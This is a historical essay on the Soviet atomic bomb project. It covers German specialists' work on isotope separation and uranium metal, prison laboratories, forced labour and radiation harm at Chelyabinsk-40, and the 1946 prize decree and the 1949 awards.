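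The first diffusion plant, in the Urals, went into operation in 1948 but at first produced nothing. In October, officials brought in Hertz, Thiessen and the theorist Heinz Barwich, among others. Nobody told the three Germans what the place was called, so they named it Kefirstadt after the kefir they drank every day for over a month. Damp air was turning the gas into a powder that stuck inside the machines. Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed treating the surfaces with a hot mixture of fluorine and air to protect them. Even after the repairs, the plant could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent. Enriching it to 90 per cent required an electromagnetic separator that Lev Artsimovich had built in Moscow.

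Von Ardenne worked on the same kind of separator, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field that bends the lighter ones more sharply. His group moved to Leningrad to use a bigger magnet and still got poor results. In its 1957 supplement on the Sinop institute, the CIA blames a Soviet specialist who knew that the Germans' magnet was badly adjusted and did not tell them. The specialist put one of their ion sources in his own magnet, where it worked well. When officials berated the Germans for failing, Artsimovich revealed what the specialist had done and protested. The story comes from returned Germans, who had an obvious interest in telling it, but they could hardly have invented Artsimovich's defence of them to flatter themselves.

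It is also consistent with how the Soviet side organised the work. Soviet-only teams studied the same problems in parallel and received the Germans' data, while the Germans rarely if ever saw Soviet data. This protected secrets and let the Soviets check the Germans' honesty, but it also led the Germans to repeat work others had already done.

Steenbeck's group, with Zippe in charge of experiments, tried to separate isotopes in a centrifuge. The heavier gas collects at the wall of a fast-spinning cylinder. The separation depends on the difference between the isotopes' masses, which makes the method attractive for heavy elements, but the cylinder must spin so fast that it may fly apart. On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium within a month or stop. The group succeeded on 21 March, using light, thin-walled rotors, one of which spun on a needle.

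### Uranium metal at Elektrostal

Riehl's group was much smaller, with 14 German specialists, or 31 Germans counting their families. They worked in a former munitions works at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, and nearly all their equipment came from Germany. On one visit Zavenyagin asked the Russian workmen where each piece of apparatus came from, and every time they answered that it was German. When a rat ran past, he said, "That clearly is ours." On another visit Riehl complained to him that a vacuum furnace was missing. Zavenyagin found that it had gone to Siberia by mistake and had it back by cargo plane in two days.

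Riehl had to turn uranium ore into very pure metal for the reactors:

1. His chemists first purified the uranium by repeated crystallisation, which was slow. They switched to extracting it with ether after Riehl read about the method in the published American report on the bomb.
2. They heated the purified oxide with calcium, which removes the oxygen and leaves metal. The metal was not pure enough until they replaced the oxide with uranium tetrafluoride, on the advice of a Soviet scientist.
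3. They melted the metal in a vacuum and cast it.

By mid-1946, according to the CIA, the plant was making a tonne of pure uranium metal a month. Either output rose quickly after that or the figure is too low, because Kurchatov's experimental reactor needed tens of tonnes by December.

In November 1946 the uranium metal was found to contain nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron. Investigators suspected the German calcium and the graphite moulds, and the failure was dangerous for Riehl as a foreigner. He remembered that Auer had stored its uranium oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that NKVD officers had swept up the last of the oxide from the floor along with the dirt. He wrote that this explanation eased the mood.

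After the test of August 1949, the state made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour and gave him a first-class Stalin Prize, one of its highest awards for scientific and technical work. The only other employee of the plant to become a Hero was its director. In all, Riehl received more than 250,000 roubles and other rewards, but he wanted to leave. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and could run without him, but the project's managers offered him a job extracting uranium from Estonian shale. He turned that down and accepted a post at Sungul.

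### Laboratory B

Laboratory B, at Sungul, occupied a former sanatorium on a lake peninsula, about 30 kilometres from the plutonium complex in the Urals. It studied how radiation affects living things and how to separate the radioactive products of a reactor. *German Specialists in Soviet Atomic Project* (Guskova, 2012) lists its staff as invited Germans, Soviet citizens serving sentences, free employees, and people with restricted rights, such as ethnic Germans from the Volga.

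Its best-known prisoner was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky. He had worked in Berlin for nearly 20 years, including the whole war, and Soviet troops arrested him there in 1945. He received a long sentence and was held in a labour camp in Kazakhstan until the security services moved him to Sungul in 1947 to run its radiobiology department. Several of his new colleagues were Germans from the same Berlin research centre. Riehl had got two of them out of the Krasnogorsk camp by telling Zavenyagin that he needed them, and they moved to Sungul when there was little for them to do at Elektrostal.

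The CIA's *Atomic Energy Institute at Sungul* (1955) includes a former inmate's list of monthly salaries from about 1948. Germans on contract earned 4,000 roubles, and prisoners of war earned between 900 and 2,400. Timofeev-Ressovsky and the chemist Sergei Voznesensky, who ran the other department, earned 1,500 because convicts were not entitled to more. A convict in charge of a department earned less than half as much as a German on contract who worked in it, but considerably more than a free engineer on 900 roubles. At the end of 1948 every German received a bonus of 300 roubles, which the informant took as encouragement to work harder, since they had achieved very little so far.

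For the first two years the scientists mostly held discussions, because there was hardly any equipment and builders were still altering the sanatorium. A displeased general from Moscow ordered them to set up small laboratories at once. Shipments of waste from plutonium production began in late 1950, some in leaking containers. Staff who handled it got extra milk, blood tests and two more weeks of holiday. The Germans were careful, but some Soviet staff ignored the rules and burned themselves.

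Timofeev-Ressovsky, a convict in a security-service laboratory, studied inherited radiation damage in fruit flies, fish and small mammals. Altshuler nearly lost his post for defending this kind of genetics, but Timofeev-Ressovsky continued practising it for more than a year after the party condemned it. In the winter of 1949–50, the colonel in charge heard criticism of the genetic research and stopped it. One of the younger scientists kept working on plants and described the work as the study of radiation's effects on cells.

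The laboratory contributed little to the bomb and won no Stalin Prizes. Its chemists did develop the first Soviet methods for isolating strontium-90 and caesium-137 from fission products, and the CIA supplement on Sungul credits the Germans with helping to start a Soviet programme in radiation medicine.

### How a sharashka got people to work

The security services had used prison laboratories since around 1930. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted engineers educated before the revolution but needed them, so they accused them of sabotage and put them to work as prisoners. The engineers often found it easy to choose this work.

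Imprisoned scientists had an obvious reason to work on the project, because the alternative was a camp. A prisoner who came from Kazakhstan to Sungul left hard labour and hunger for a laboratory, a salary and enough food, and he could practise his profession again. Timofeev-Ressovsky also had family there, since staff lists show that his wife, Elena, worked at Sungul as a scientific assistant. Release was possible as well. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev had designed a bomber as a prisoner and was freed in 1941. At Hertz's institute, a theoretical physicist named Krutkov, whom Oleynikov describes as a former convict, shared a Stalin Prize with Hertz and Barwich for their work on controlling diffusion plants. Krutkov received 20,000 roubles and the Germans 40,000 each.

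Nobody needed to threaten a man in this position, because any officer could send him back. The state had to offer only a modest laboratory, which was attractive because of the misery the state had created. The arrangement was less good at producing enthusiasm. The CIA's informants thought Timofeev-Ressovsky defeatist and not much interested in his work. They saw him during years when he had poor equipment and then lost his main line of research, so imprisonment may not have been the only cause. Voznesensky, also a convict, worked hard and still accomplished little. Sungul is a poor test of what imprisoned scientists could do, because the project's leaders never gave it an important task.

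German prisoners of war weighed Soviet offers differently because they had a home to go back to. At Sinop the Soviet managers offered them contracts at higher pay. Many signed, but others suspected that signing would delay their return. At Sungul a general repeatedly pressed Gerhard Jung, the professor who led the prisoners' team, to sign, but he kept refusing. Another group refused to do any work at Sukhumi, and still refused after the authorities moved them to Sungul. In 1949 the authorities sent them to camps with many other prisoners to await repatriation. This treatment was far milder than Riewe's 25 years, perhaps because they had never agreed to do anything and because officials did not see their refusal as organised sabotage.

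The threat of a camp was weaker for the German specialists because they expected to pass through one on the way home. Those who wanted to leave also risked being kept longer if they were too useful.

### Waiting to go home

In the autumn of 1952 the Soviet authorities took most of the Germans off classified work and gathered them at Sukhumi to "cool off", so that what they knew would be out of date before they could take it to the West. There the Germans did research on semiconductors and other unclassified subjects, trained Soviet successors, and could publish for the first time. The first group went home in March 1955, after about two and a half years. Steenbeck had asked Beria in 1950 for contracts with an end date. Zippe received one that November but still spent two years in a transit camp in Kiev.

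Germans who refused a contract did not necessarily leave the Soviet Union much sooner. Some prisoners of war who had left the institutes in 1949 were apparently in a Soviet camp until October 1954. Thiessen, Steenbeck and Pose, who all led research groups, were among the last to leave.

Von Ardenne did best. He had arranged in 1945 to keep ownership of his Berlin equipment, and he took it back with him. He used the money from a Stalin Prize to buy land in East Germany for a private institute.

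The delay made most of what the Germans knew less useful to others, though the CIA still interviewed enough of them to fill six reports. It did not make their knowledge of the centrifuge less useful at all. At a conference in 1957, Zippe realised that Steenbeck's group had been ahead of everyone in the West. He patented the design, with the consent of a Soviet representative in Vienna, and repeated the experiments at the University of Virginia. A Soviet engineer who had continued developing the machine later accused him of stealing the credit, and said the Soviet side had not protested because it wanted to keep its own centrifuges secret.

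### How much the Germans contributed

Artemov and Vodichev report and accept Melnikova's judgement that the Germans and the prisoners of war made a minimal contribution. The CIA's analysts called it considerable and thought it had sped up every part of Soviet nuclear research. Oleynikov, who worked at the second Soviet weapons laboratory, argues that the Soviet Union did not need the Germans to build a bomb but got one sooner because of them. He writes that German resources saved up to five years. That figure includes the uranium and the instruments, and it relies on American estimates that the Soviet Union would need ten years, so it is weak evidence of how much the scientists contributed. Kurchatov's estimate that the uranium saved one year is more plausible.

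The strongest evidence that the German scientists mattered is their work on uranium metal. No reactor could start without it, and the CIA thought Riehl's group had probably brought production forward by 6 to 12 months in 1946. Some Soviet accounts hold that a Moscow institute had tested the tetrafluoride method in 1944 and had it ready by 1946. If so, the group saved less time. But the state made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour, which suggests it valued his work, since honouring a German in secret had no propaganda value.

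Isotope separation came too late for the first bomb, which used plutonium. After that, the German barriers and Werner Schuetze's mass spectrometer, which measured how well each part of a diffusion plant was working, helped to expand production of enriched uranium. Hertz's method of separation never reached industrial use. The CIA's estimates are less reliable here because they rest on what returning Germans said, and the Germans did not know what the Soviet teams had achieved. For example, the agency's analysts thought the Germans had probably contributed significantly to heavy water, but Oleynikov shows that the plant the Germans designed in the far north foamed up, ran irregularly and was a worthless investment. The analysts also saw little promise in the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium in both Europe and the Soviet Union.

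Almost no one disputes that the Germans had little part in weapon design. They came closest when Georgy Flerov visited Sukhumi and described the problem of plutonium exploding too early, apparently hoping for ideas. The CIA doubted that the Germans had contributed directly, and the Soviet authorities had taken care to prevent this. Its analysts did think the Germans had helped indirectly, by freeing Soviet scientists to work on the weapons.

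Melnikova's verdict and the CIA's are closer than they sound. The few hundred Germans were a tiny part of a workforce of several hundred thousand, and most of them did work that Soviet specialists could have done later. But Riehl's small group happened to know how to make a metal that the whole project was waiting for in 1946. Although the state had tricked Riehl into coming, it could get that knowledge from him because he had done the work before and anyone could test the metal he produced.

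## Prisoners, soldiers and plutonium workers at Chelyabinsk-40

The uranium metal from Riehl's plant went into a reactor in the Urals that prisoners, exiles and soldiers had built. The reactor belonged to Combine No. 817, the first Soviet plutonium complex, near the town of Kyshtym. The complex also had a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and a workshop to shape it into half-spheres for bombs. Its staff lived about 10 kilometres away in the closed city of Chelyabinsk-40, now Ozersk. The complex still operates under the name Mayak.

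Scientists in Moscow also knowingly depended on forced labour. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, by the biologist Zhores Medvedev, quotes a 1989 interview in which Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy at Laboratory No. 2, said that prisoners had put up the building for the first experimental reactor. He said the laboratory's club had been their prison, with machine-gun towers at the corners of the wall. In September 1949 Sergei Vavilov asked Beria for prisoners to build a garage for the Academy of Sciences and housing for the staff of FIAN, Sakharov's institute. The MVD refused because it already had more building work than it could handle.

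### Who built the plant

On 1 January 1946 the site had 494 builders. Of these, 74 were free specialists and 420 were ethnic Germans, mostly from the Volga, whom the state had deported during the war and conscripted as labourers. They spent the winter in 30-person dugouts and in barns that a fishing collective had left on the lake shore. By 1948, when the reactor started, about 45,000 people were building the complex.

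The first convicts arrived in May 1946, and by the end of 1947 the camp held 20,376 prisoners. Its commander, the MVD general M. M. Tsarevsky, also ran the construction project. The army supplied construction battalions of a thousand or more men each, and had 16,200 soldiers on the site in 1949. In the second half of 1947 the MVD sent another 14,500 people, petty offenders whom a decree that January had freed from the camps. They drew wages but were not given their release papers, lived in separate garrisons, and could spend up to 20 days under arrest for going out without written permission.

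Many of the soldiers were under suspicion themselves. Anatoly Vyshimirsky's battalion consisted mainly of men who had lived under German occupation. At Kyshtym he met others who had survived German prison camps and never been allowed home. Another soldier, Anatoly Osipov, remembered that the authorities sorted former prisoners of war by who had liberated them. Men freed by the Americans got the worst barracks, food and clothing. Those freed by the British did slightly better, and men who had never been in German hands did best.

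Medvedev concludes that there was no real difference between the soldiers and the prisoners. He relies on letters that a few builders wrote some forty years later, after reading a newspaper article. He probably goes too far, since the soldiers had their own hospital and were not serving a sentence. But the government postponed their demobilisation to protect the secret, so, like the convicts, they could not go home.

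The MVD's rule was to send only ordinary criminals to the atomic sites and keep out anyone convicted of anti-Soviet activity, but it did not always follow this rule. I. P. Samokhvalov, a Chelyabinsk schoolboy, was not yet 16 when the police arrested him for "anti-Sovietism". He got five years and reached the Kyshtym camp at the end of 1946.

Osipov wrote that only prisoners with sentences of 10 to 15 years worked on the separation plant's 151-metre chimney, and that men fell to their deaths from it every day. Daily deaths are hard to believe, because they would have meant several times as many deaths as the site recorded. Its records list seven deaths among prisoners from all causes in January 1947 and eight in February, equivalent to a little over 1 per cent a year. The main recorded causes were accidents, drinking acetone or cologne, and suicide. However, two months are a small sample,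 and the chimney may have been built later.

### Counting the prisoners

Medvedev gives these camp counts for the project's main sites, mostly from an archival guide to the Soviet camps:

| Site | Date | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40 (plutonium) | end of 1947 | 20,376 |
| Arzamas-16 (weapons laboratory) | end of 1947 | more than 10,000 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 (uranium enrichment) | 1950–51 | more than 18,000 |
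| Combine No. 6 (Central Asian uranium mines) | 1950 | 7,210 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 (underground plutonium plant) | 1 January 1953 | 27,314 |

The table's figures add up to about 83,000, but they come from different dates, so these five sites probably never held that many at once. But the table leaves out several smaller camps and the uranium mines of Kolyma, in the far north-east. It also leaves out the mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were working in 1948.

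Some published totals are much higher. Medvedev himself wrote of "millions of prisoners" in an earlier Moscow Times article, *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, and quoted a CIA document that put 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40, along with 25,000 men who had fought for the Germans under General Vlasov. But Siddiqi cites a figure of 2,472,247 prisoners in all Soviet camps at the start of 1953, so millions could not have been building atomic plants at any one time.

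Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a prisoner. The 14,500 freed offenders and the soldiers were legally free, and the deported Germans had never been tried. Counting everyone who could not leave gives a number at least twice as high as counting only convicts. The number is also higher if it includes everyone who ever passed through a camp, rather than those present on one day. Secrecy also left room for guesswork. The CIA's 25,000 "Vlasov soldiers" were very likely the ordinary construction battalions, which did include many former prisoners of war.

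Even by the narrow definition, convicts were the largest group of builders at Chelyabinsk-40 or close to it, though probably fewer than half. The state had turned to convicts in the uranium mines because nobody would volunteer to work the Central Asian deposits. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry had 500 workers. That December Stalin handed the industry to the NKVD, which sent deported Crimean Tatars and convicts with mining or technical experience. Moldavian deportees at the mines gained the right to go home in 1948, but the authorities kept them there because they knew too much. In 1950 the managers began moving them away from the most dangerous jobs.

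### Food, shorter sentences and wages

*The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development* describes the typical camp enterprise as a huge project in a remote place that needed many unskilled workers. Chelyabinsk-40 was also remote, but building a reactor takes skilled welders, electricians and concrete workers as well. It is much harder to force prisoners to weld carefully than to dig, so the MVD used rewards as well as force.

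The oldest reward was a bigger food ration for prisoners who beat the work norm. At favoured building sites, a good day's work also counted as more than one day of the sentence. From September 1948, prisoners who regularly met their norms and needed a rest could spend two weeks a year in a separate barracks with proper bedding and better food, and many tried hard to get in. Ordinary conditions in the camp were poor enough to make these things rewards. The diet lacked vitamins, so the medical service handed out half a glass a day of an infusion of pine needles or birch leaves.

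In 1950 the government introduced wages throughout the camps, with deductions for food and clothing. The first reactor and the separation plant were running by then, so the wages could not have contributed to the first bomb, but they came in time for the second set of plants, in Siberia.

### Why managers wanted fewer prisoners

Artemov and Vodichev note that the project's leaders tried to replace the prisoners and exiles among the builders with other workers. One reason must have been the prisoners' health. Many arrived with tuberculosis, syphilis, typhus or the effects of starvation. In the last quarter of 1946, the site lost 4,700 working days to skin disease alone among the prisoners and deported Germans, because they had no hot water and nobody treated their small injuries.

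Prisoners were also a security risk at a secret site. Kuznetsov's history of the Urals closed cities, *Закрытые города Урала* (2008), describes a lively trade in boots, potatoes, vodka and even champagne between prisoners and free workers at the atomic sites. Free workers also smuggled out prisoners' letters. At the enrichment plant's construction site, a convict named Klimanov, who was serving ten years, worked for a long time in the office that handled secret documents. In several camp sections, the secretaries were prisoners with access to a telephone. Managers evidently gave prisoners these jobs because they were short of literate staff.

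Beria ordered people from enemy nations removed from the plutonium site, but the construction managers had deadlines to meet and could not spare anyone healthy. They did not send most of the deported Germans away until 1948, shortly before the reactor started.

Sakharov wrote that about 50 prisoners, former soldiers, broke out of the camp at Arzamas-16, and that three divisions of MVD troops surrounded and killed them. Three divisions seems far too many for 50 men. Afterwards the authorities replaced prisoners serving long sentences, who therefore had nothing to lose, with prisoners serving short ones. But the new prisoners would soon be free, and they knew where the laboratory was.

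### What happened when a sentence ended

At first the authorities hoped that released prisoners would stay on as paid workers. In August 1948 Stalin signed a resolution that set up a special regime for those who volunteered to stay at the main atomic plants. At the end of the month Arzamas-16 freed 2,292 people. According to a history of the town, they had no proper clothes and worked badly, and many said openly that they had served their time and did not want to be in prison again. On 7 December the MVD ordered 2,000 freed prisoners moved from the site to a special camp in Kolyma.

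People from Chelyabinsk-40 were also sent to Kolyma in 1949. Samokhvalov had already been released, but that September guards put him and other former prisoners into cattle wagons fitted with searchlights. A steamer took them across the Sea of Okhotsk to Magadan, the port for Kolyma, and he was sent to a mine called "Longed-for One". Tamara L., a young woman who had worked at Chelyabinsk-40 and married a soldier there, had left a month earlier with her husband and their three-month-old son. In Magadan, officials told the soldiers they were demobilised and made them sign three-year contracts. The family went to the same mine and lived in a communal mud hut.

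By the end of the 1949 sailing season, 5,665 people had arrived in this way, according to S. M. Melnikov, a teacher in Magadan who worked in the local police archives. On 1 January 1952 there were 10,348, all under guard. The ministry classed them as "special contingent", the official term for unfree labour on the atomic sites, although many had finished their sentences and others had never been sentenced. It began releasing them in 1954, but they had to promise permanent silence and could not settle near a frontier.

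Some of the best-qualified builders avoided Kolyma because the plants offered them jobs. For the others, the reward of a shorter sentence was close to a fraud, since working hard to get out early only got them to Kolyma sooner. It may still have worked as an incentive as long as the prisoners in the camp did not know where those released were sent.

### The reactor repair of 1949

The people who then ran the plant were free employees, in the Soviet sense. The reactor was a stack of graphite with 1,124 vertical aluminium tubes, which held about 40,000 small uranium blocks, each in a thin aluminium jacket. Water flowed through the tubes to cool the blocks. The graphite had to stay dry, but within months of the reactor's start in June 1948, the tubes had corroded and were leaking into it. The operators had to shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949.

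The designers had provided a fairly safe way to empty the reactor, which was to drop the uranium blocks out of the bottom into a pool of water. But the drop could tear the blocks' jackets, and a torn block could not go back into the reactor. The project did not have enough uranium for a second load, and nobody could tell whether the first load already contained enough plutonium for a bomb. The other way was to pull the blocks up through the top into the reactor hall, inspect each one and keep the intact ones, but by then the blocks were intensely radioactive and hotter than boiling water.

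Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose the second way. A.K. Kruglov, who was working at the plant, later wrote that nobody could take the blocks out like this without being irradiated. A Russian history from 1995 described the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load". Workers took out some 39,000 blocks in 39 days, in six-hour shifts around the clock. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer at the time, recalled that all the men employed at the plant and thousands of prisoners took part. Seven months later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

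Kurchatov went into the hall himself to sort blocks, because only he had experience with damaged fuel. The plant's museum has a film badge that recorded 42 roentgens for him in a single day, though it is not clear whether that was during the repair. A dose of about 100 roentgens can cause radiation sickness. Medvedev believes the work shortened Kurchatov's life, which is possible but hard to prove, because Kurchatov died eleven years later. Medvedev also says the repair undoubtedly had more victims than the Chernobyl clean-up. He has no count to support this, and a count may be impossible because the prisoners had no dosimeters.

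Slavsky said that nobody thought about the danger and that, except for Kurchatov, "we simply didn't know anything". That may be true of the men on the shifts, but it can't be true of the four leaders, who rejected an available safer method. They knew the work would make people ill, although nobody in 1949 knew how many cancers would follow.

### The operators

After the blocks had cooled in water for some weeks, they went to the separation plant, where workers dissolved them in nitric acid and extracted the plutonium from a solution that also contained the reactor's other radioactive products. Many of the operators were young women, often straight from technical school. In an ordinary year their work was more dangerous than the reactor staff's, because dissolving the fuel released radioactive material that they could inhale or touch.

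In 1951 workers at the separation plant received an average of 113 rem. (The rem measures the biological effect of radiation, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives roughly one rem.) Most countries now limit nuclear workers to an average of 2 rem a year. The body can repair some of the damage from a dose spread over a year, so an operator who received 113 rem would not necessarily have collapsed. But the plant's doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while plutonium production was getting started.

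The harm was greater than either figure shows. Almost nobody measured doses in the first months. The film badges introduced later recorded only gamma rays from outside the body and could not detect plutonium dust in the lungs. Staff developed them at the end of the shift or the week, after the worker had received the dose. The plant introduced effective respirators only in 1952.

The 2,089 cases also exclude prisoners and soldiers. The doctor Angelina Guskova recalled that in 1951 she treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench beside the separation plant. They had never been inside the plant, but radioactive waste had soaked into the soil. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose.

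Managers learned more about all this every year. By 1949, when the plant issued its first rules on protecting workers' health, several people had received lethal doses. Operators had a harder time finding out, because in February 1949 the Special Committee replaced the technical vocabulary with code words. Kuznetsov's examples include "fumigation" for "irradiation" and "waste gases" for "harmful radiation". Doctors had to record radiation sickness as "vegetative-vascular dystonia", a vague term for nervous and circulatory complaints, so a sick operator could read her own medical file without learning what was wrong with her.

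Holloway (2004), reviewing Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, finds that Kruglov showed how the rush for results led the project to neglect its workers' health, but never questioned the rush. The rush to the first test explains the decision of January 1949 well, but not the radiation doses of 1951, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb. By then the managers were trying to build an arsenal, and stopping the plant for repairs would have halted plutonium production.

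The authorities treated people outside the fence no better. The separation plant poured liquid waste into the Techa river, and villagers downstream drank the water and gave it to their animals. According to later official reports, 124,000 people were affected and there were 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities did not resettle any of the villages until 1955, because warning the villagers would have revealed what the plant made.

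### Did comfort buy acceptance?

Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) tries to explain why people put up with such places by comparing Ozersk with Richland, the town for workers at the American plutonium plant at Hanford. She argues that plutonium workers in both towns gave up political freedoms and control over what happened to their bodies in return for good housing, full shops and secure jobs. The governments kept prisoners, soldiers and migrant labourers outside these comfortable towns and gave them much of the dirtiest work.

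Chelyabinsk-40 fits her account of who was left outside. The men in the trench, Tamara L. and the villagers on the Techa bore the risks and got none of the comforts. Residents did lose freedoms. I. M. Tkachenko, Beria's authorised representative at the plant, banned holiday parades because, he said, a spy could count the marchers and work out how much plutonium the plant produced. He personally took down notices of party meetings if they gave the agenda. Even a holiday outside was a privilege, which the Special Committee granted in May 1949 to some of the fitters installing equipment, provided they had worked there a long time and met their targets.

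But the comforts mostly came too late to explain why people worked at the plant in the years of the worst known doses. One operator received 113 rem in 1951, and the town's housing stayed poor until after Stalin's death. Workers did get better food early on, and some may have believed promises about the future town. Still, the simpler explanation for the early years is that the state had assigned many of them to the plant, they could not leave, and nobody had told them how dangerous it was.

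Workers could hardly have accepted the risk in exchange for a flat before they understood it, and their doctors had to call radiation sickness by another name. Brown acknowledges how rough the early years were, and her argument that workers made a bargain is more convincing for the later 1950s, when the town had something to offer and its residents had seen enough colleagues fall ill to have a fair idea of the danger.

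## Prizes, threats and the protection of physics

The operators at Chelyabinsk-40 did not know what they were risking. A secret government decree of 21 March 1946 set out quite precisely what senior scientists could win for each result the project needed. There was no matching list of penalties, so the scientists had to guess what would happen to them if they failed.

### The price list of March 1946

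Scientists competed for ordinary Soviet state prizes with whatever they had achieved in a broad field. The 1946 decree instead named in advance the results it would reward and sorted them into five classes. *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства* (Козлов, 2024) describes these classes. The third column below converts the prize money into years of average pay, at about 600 roubles a month, the wage that Артёмов's figures imply.

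| Prize | Cash for the leader (roubles) | Years of average pay | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 140 | a tested atomic bomb; an industrial method of making plutonium |
| Second | 700,000 | 97 | the design of a plutonium plant; an industrial method of making pure uranium metal |
| Third | 500,000 | 70 | pure graphite; a protective coating for uranium rods |
| Fourth | 250,000 | 35 | one of the main parts of the bomb; remote control of a plant |
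| Fifth | 100,000 | 14 | laboratory instruments; a useful improvement to a factory process |

These sums went to the person who led the work. His three to five main colleagues shared half as much, and everyone else involved shared another half, so the leader received as much as all the others together.

A first-prize winner also became a Hero of Socialist Labour and a Stalin Prize laureate. The state gave him a furnished house, a dacha (a country house) anywhere in the Soviet Union, and a car. His children could study anywhere at public expense, and he and his wife could travel free by train, ship and plane for the rest of their lives. Every three years he could spend three to six months abroad doing research. His salary doubled for as long as he stayed in the field.

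The decree also rewarded work other than weapons. A fundamental discovery about the atomic nucleus or cosmic rays qualified for a first prize, so a physicist who disliked weapons work could still aim for one. A system for protecting people who worked with atomic installations qualified for a third prize, but the radiation doses at Chelyabinsk-40 five years later suggest that nobody had developed an effective system.

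The decree was of limited use as advertising because only people who worked on the project, or whom it might recruit, could read it, and they saw only the parts that concerned them. But the government could pay 10 to 50 per cent of a prize before it made a final decision, so some people received money early.

In 1946 the government also raised scientists' pay in general, sometimes several-fold. Scientists did not have to join the project to benefit, so the raise gave a physicist no reason to leave his own institute for Kurchatov's. But it made science a much better career for the students the secret faculties needed.

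### The awards of October 1949

The government announced its awards, in secret, two months to the day after the first test. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, Beria reported the results to Stalin on 28 October 1949 and the awards followed on 29 October. By Козлов's count, 177 people became Stalin Prize laureates, 39 of them in the first class, 113 in the second and 25 in the third. The government set aside about 16.5 million roubles, on top of what it had already paid out. The main awards were:

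- Kurchatov and Khariton: 1 million roubles each, a furnished house and a dacha. Kurchatov had already received half of his money and a ZIS-110 limousine.
- Nikolai Dollezhal, who designed the plutonium reactor, Vitaly Khlopin, who led the work on extracting the plutonium, and Andrei Bochvar, who led the work on turning it into metal: 700,000 roubles each and a choice of house or dacha. Riehl received the same sum and a car.
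- Kirill Shchelkin, Khariton's deputy: 250,000 roubles and a dacha. Eight others, including Zeldovich and Flerov, also received dachas.
- Landau: 100,000 roubles and a second-class Stalin Prize.
- Three less prominent specialists: 15,000 roubles each, about two years' average pay, and the same class of Stalin Prize as Landau.

(Oleynikov's figure for Riehl, more than 250,000 roubles, is much lower, but 700,000 is exactly what the decree had promised for pure uranium metal.)

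Most winners got the free schooling and travel, but only the six men who received 700,000 roubles or more got the double salary. Козлов mentions no foreign trips among the awards, and Beria would probably not have let Khariton spend six months in Cambridge. The state did not always pay the full amount. The decree had promised the leader 500,000 roubles for a coating for the uranium rods, but Professor R. S. Ambartsumian got 100,000 for one and six colleagues got 25,000 each, without a Stalin Prize.

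Later awards went to more people. In December 1953 more than 400 people shared about 10 million roubles for the hydrogen bomb and new atomic bombs. Sakharov and Tamm each received 500,000 roubles, along with cars, dachas and double pay. After the 1961 currency reform, Sakharov's prize was worth 50,000 new roubles, about a third of the savings he gave away in 1969.

Козлов concludes that the prizes drove the work because people knew the reward before they solved the problem, but this shows only that the prizes could have motivated them. Sakharov said late in life that he had been attracted by the scale of the problems and the chance to prove, above all to himself, what he could do. Ordinary staff seem to have thought more about material things. Артёмов cites a retrospective survey in one closed atomic city, where three-quarters of the residents recruited in those years said they had hoped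 for better housing and 70 per cent for good pay and supplies, while only 36 per cent had been looking for interesting work. If these recollections are accurate, the largest prizes went to the people who least needed the incentive. However, people who had received half a million roubles may have found it easier to say that money did not matter.

### The list that nobody has found

According to a story that circulated among Soviet scientists, Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the first test failed. One man would be shot, another would get twenty years, and another ten. When the bomb worked, Beria crossed out "execution" on the list and wrote "Hero of Socialist Labour".

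The 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books states as fact that Stalin and Beria had a list of leading scientists to arrest. But Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2018 that nobody had ever found such a list and that he did not think the story was true. He still values the story as evidence of how the scientists saw their position.

The prize decree is another reason to doubt the story. The honours of 1949 came in grades because the government had set those grades in 1946, when it promised a million roubles and the Hero's title for a tested bomb. Kurchatov had also kept his post after missing his first deadline by two years. Still, Beria could have arrested people without a list, and he would have found it harder to forgive a failed explosion in front of him than a delay.

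Beria suspected the scientists of deceiving him. At the plutonium plant he asked Anatoly Aleksandrov, the physicist who had taken over Kapitsa's institute, how anyone could know that a piece of metal was plutonium. Aleksandrov told him to feel it, because plutonium's radioactivity keeps it warm. Beria replied that Aleksandrov could have heated it. Aleksandrov suggested he stay all night and see that it did not cool down, and Beria walked off. Shortly after the first test, Beria drove to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946, and asked whether this explosion had looked the same. Since he was this suspicious even when the work succeeded, he would probably have taken a failure for sabotage.

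The younger designers apparently thought the danger was mainly to their superiors. Reed and Kramish, in *Trinity at Dubna* (1996), describe a reunion of project veterans and write that the designers' bosses would have been punished if the first test had failed.

### Who was punished

The people who did go on trial were usually less directly involved in building the bomb. Soviet factories were used to delivering goods late or below specification, since their customers could seldom buy elsewhere. The atomic project treated such lapses as sabotage. When the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals received a faulty valve for a vacuum pump, the managers of the factory that made it went on trial, and the head of the ministry department above them lost his job.

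Slavsky, who was in charge of graphite supply before he ran the plutonium reactor, called the job walking on a razor's edge. When the Moscow factory could not make graphite pure enough, the Special Committee summoned the officials in charge. Slavsky recalled that they left feeling as if they had been standing on a chair with a noose round their necks and someone had removed it. He said they then carried out a "pogrom" at the factory. The official report mentioned only organisational and technical measures and successful suggestions for improvement. The factory then learned to make pure graphite.

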